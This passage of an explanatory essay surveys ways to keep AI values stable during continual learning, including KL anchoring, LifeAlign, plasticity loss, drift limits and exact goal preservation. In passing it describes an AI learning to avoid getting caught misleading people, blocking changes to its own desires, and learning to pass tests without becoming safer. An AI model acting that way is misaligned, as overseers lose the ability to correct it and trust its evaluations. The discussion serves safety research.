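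Stopping updates after a fixed time is not a good compromise. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early works if the model learns the true pattern before the noise. But "don't mislead people" may be no simpler to learn than "don't get caught misleading people". Byrnes expects an AI to learn the second rule first, because people visibly react when they catch it. He would rather stop updates selectively, as he thinks happens with human compassion. People learn compassion from those around them, and they don't unlearn it when they think about someone far away.

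An AI might also block changes to its own desires, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so he won't become addicted. This is useful if its desires are good, but it also stops people from correcting bad ones.

A reader commenting on the post disputes the claim about new situations. The reader argues that models such as Claude already reason about strange cases using moral intuitions from their training, and that much of human morality comes from culture. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffering every day. Byrnes answers a similar point by noting that the internet is full of science fiction, so those strange cases are not really new to the model in the way that today's world would have been new to an ancient Egyptian.

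The comment weakens the case that an AI needs humanlike instincts. But its example is also a reason not to fix an AI's values permanently, since the people of a culture can be badly wrong without knowing it. Byrnes offers no solution. Today's language models don't separate desires from beliefs, so their developers can't easily try the design he describes.

### Anchoring a model to its earlier self

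Developers can instead let all the weights change but penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version. Kaczér and colleagues use the formula

L = L_new(θ) + λ × D(θ, θ₀).

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the original ones. L_new measures how badly the model does on the new examples, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the current and original models predict the same text. A larger λ keeps the current model's predictions closer to the original's.

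Small changes incur almost no penalty. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and otherwise complies. If the new version refuses 85% of the time, D is about 0.012. If it refuses 50% of the time, D is about 0.51. The second change is eight times as large, but its penalty is about 40 times as large.

Kaczér and colleagues trained models on harmful answers in four narrow fields (code, law, medicine and security) and compared several ways of preventing emergent misalignment. The anchor prevented most of it and kept the answers coherent. But it penalizes good and bad changes alike, so it also hindered learning on a harmless arithmetic task whose rules differed from what the model already knew. The protection may not last, because earlier work they cite found that misalignment spread after only a little further training without the anchor.

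Mixing good examples into the training data worked better overall. Random examples helped only moderately and made the answers less coherent. The best results came from examples that were much more probable under an aligned model than under deliberately misaligned ones. Many of these were refusals, and the researchers had to filter them out because training on them led to incoherent answers to ordinary questions. None of the methods was perfect, and the tests used fairly small models.

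A simplified anchor shows what the penalty does to bias. Suppose the right behaviour has moved by d since the start, and biased feedback points to d + b. If the penalty is the squared distance from the starting point, multiplied by λ, the system settles at a distance of

(d + b) / (1 + λ).

With λ at 3, it takes on a quarter of the bias and a quarter of the legitimate change. An anchor therefore limits bias permanently, which slower learning can't do, but it limits corrections just as much. An anchor suits a system that began with good values and operates where d stays small.

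Developers also have to decide which version to use as the anchor. If they always use the latest release, many small shifts in the same direction can add up to a large one, but if they always use the first, the anchor goes out of date. One option is to move the anchor only after people have examined a new release and approved its behaviour as a whole.

### Repeating the character training

Training can also restore a model's character after each round of learning. Suppose each day of user feedback moves a model 0.01 units further from its intended character. Without correction, it will be 3.65 units away after a year. If a little character training each night removes 20% of the accumulated distance, the distance levels off at 0.04 units. The proposal to add such training before each of a model's daily releases relies on this effect.

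Chan objects that the reinforcement learning that aligns a model is such a large and expensive part of building it that developers can't keep repeating it. The mixed-in examples suggest that smaller amounts of training can achieve some of the same effect.

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The model learned from six datasets in turn, covering following instructions, matching human preferences, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Each example paired a better answer with a worse one.

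The LifeAlign method focuses training on what the model hasn't yet learned. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)², where p is the model's confidence in the better answer, measured relative to its starting version. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.01 when p is 0.9, so training barely changes what the model has already learned well. The method also mixes in saved examples from earlier datasets.

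After training on each dataset, LifeAlign edits the weight change before making it permanent. It first removes the weakest components of the change, which it treats as noise. It then halves the part that lies along the directions of earlier changes and leaves the rest unchanged.

The table gives scores from another AI model that judged the answers. As before, negative backward transfer means forgetting.

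| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Replay of old examples | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| Separate learned prompts | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six datasets at once | not applicable | 57.0 |

LifeAlign did about as well as training on all the datasets at once. The learned prompts had the best backward transfer but the worst final score, so a method can look stable because it learns too little. Most of LifeAlign's advantage came from editing the weight changes. That step alone gave a backward transfer of about zero and a final score of 55.6, while the adjusted loss alone gave −4.5 and 51.8. LifeAlign's backward transfer stayed slightly positive when the order of the datasets was reversed, but it was −1.7 on another model, Mistral-7B.

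These results show that a model can learn several compatible preferences without losing the earlier ones, but not that it can revise a preference well, because no later dataset was designed to overturn an earlier one. The method would halve a correction that reverses an old lesson, since the correction lies along the same direction as that lesson, but it wouldn't weaken a bad lesson in a completely new direction.

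### Networks that gradually stop learning

All the designs that keep training the weights depend on the network remaining able to learn. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found that this ability declines. Losing the ability to learn new things is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what it already knows.

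Researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens for each language, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. At first, training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest got worse after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh.

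The number of 5-billion-token stages before the decline began roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 360 stages, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights, it predicts about 9 trillion. Both predictions go well beyond the sizes tested, although they agree with earlier work that found worse fine-tuning in 1-billion-weight models after more than 2 trillion tokens and no consistent sign of it in 7-billion-weight models after 2 trillion.

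The decline was fairly small, and it did not require a changing environment, since three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed evenly throughout training. The cause is unclear. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive, but another model lost plasticity without a similar rise in inactive units. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list possible remedies, such as resetting inactive units or limiting the growth of the weights, but did not test them. It is also unknown how resetting parts of a network would affect its refusals.

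A system designed to keep learning could therefore slowly become frozen. In the opening calculation, if h fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the long-run error would rise from 0.01 to 0.05. Storing new knowledge as text avoids this problem, as does training each new version from a fresh network or an early saved copy.

### Scheduled retraining and tests that expire

Retraining on a schedule may lose very little compared with continuous learning. In the opening example, suppose developers freeze the system and correct it fully every 200 steps. Its error rises from 0 to 0.02 between corrections and averages 0.01, the same as the best continuous learner. The developers also have time to check for bias before each release. If the right behaviour changes faster, with q at 0.01, the same schedule gives an average error of 1, compared with about 0.1 for the best continuous learner, so it suits values better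 than fast-changing facts.

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends such a cycle for robots. Developers identify what the robot does badly, collect experience with those tasks, and update a copy offline. They then test the copy on new tasks, old tasks and safety rules, and release it only if it meets standards they set in advance. They keep earlier versions so they can return to them.

A single score after an update is weak evidence about what a system has learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers must also check whether an improvement lasts over time and despite interference from other tasks, whether the system can revise what it learned when the world changes, and whether the improvement carries over to new cases. Testing must also be frequent. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) warns that if tests are rare, a system's behaviour can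 diverge from its original goals without anyone noticing.

For systems that learn between tests, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes treating every evaluation as temporary. Testers would say how long they expect their results to hold. Regulators could also limit how far a system may drift from the tested version before it must be evaluated again. Developers would have to log what the system learned in use, so that investigators could trace a harmful change. Certification would become continuous, and regulators could monitor the system's behaviour as it changed.

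A drift limit needs a good measure of distance. A limit smaller than the noise in Kaplan's null test would often set off false alarms. A broad average could also stay within the limit while one important refusal disappeared. The initiative suggests checking inside the network that the mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but acknowledges that the tools for this do not yet exist.

A system that is tested constantly and learns from everything it encounters may learn from the tests, getting better at passing them without becoming safer. Testing a separate copy and then discarding it would prevent this, as long as the results did not influence training.

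Pacchiardi and colleagues think that testing after every update is impractical when each user's copy learns separately. They propose putting copies through long simulated histories before release to find out how they might change. After release, monitors would predict how each copy's behaviour would change. This may not work if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, as happens in some physical systems.

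Some tests remain useful when the right answer changes. Chan gives the example of a self-driving car that should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night. If the laws change in 2030, the correct driving changes too, but testers can still compare how the car drives by day and by night. Similarly, they could check that a model gives the same answer to supporters of rival parties. These tests detect only inconsistency, so a model that is wrong in the same way every time would pass.

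### Preserving goals exactly

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced digital systems could preserve their goals almost perfectly, even though rare errors could build up over centuries. A digital system can keep several copies of its goals, compare them and repair any damage, whereas human institutions change as their members die and successors reinterpret the rules.

Suppose that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. The system keeps five copies and once a year resets every bit to the value that most of the copies hold. A bit goes wrong only if at least three of its five copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

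10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷.

An 810-gigabyte model has about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. The chance that any of them changes permanently in 300 years is about 2%, and more copies would make it far smaller. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the operators would need to prevent a single fire or attacker from reaching all of them.

Freezing a system's goals while it keeps learning would be easiest if the goals were stored in a separate file. In present models, the goals are spread through the same weights as the knowledge, so preserving them exactly would mean keeping the whole original model, including its outdated facts. Its successors could still consult it, but it might misunderstand questions about things that had changed since its training. Keeping every weight unchanged also doesn't guarantee that the goals will keep their intended meaning in new situations.

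Exact copying also preserves mistakes. In the opening calculation, a frozen system that starts 0.5 away from the right value keeps a squared error of 0.25 forever, even if the right value never moves. With this technology, people in 1700 could have preserved their acceptance of slavery as reliably as their better values.

Preventing all reasoning that might change a system's values would make this worse, because it would also stop progress in philosophy. Technological progress might slow too, since using a new technology safely often requires answers to philosophical questions. For example, if engineers learned to build digital minds, a system would need a view on whether those minds could be harmed.

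The same storage methods can also help people correct a system. People can undo a bad update by restoring an exact copy of an earlier version. A system could also preserve a procedure for amending its values instead of a final set of values, but the procedure would work only as long as the people or institutions it names still exist.
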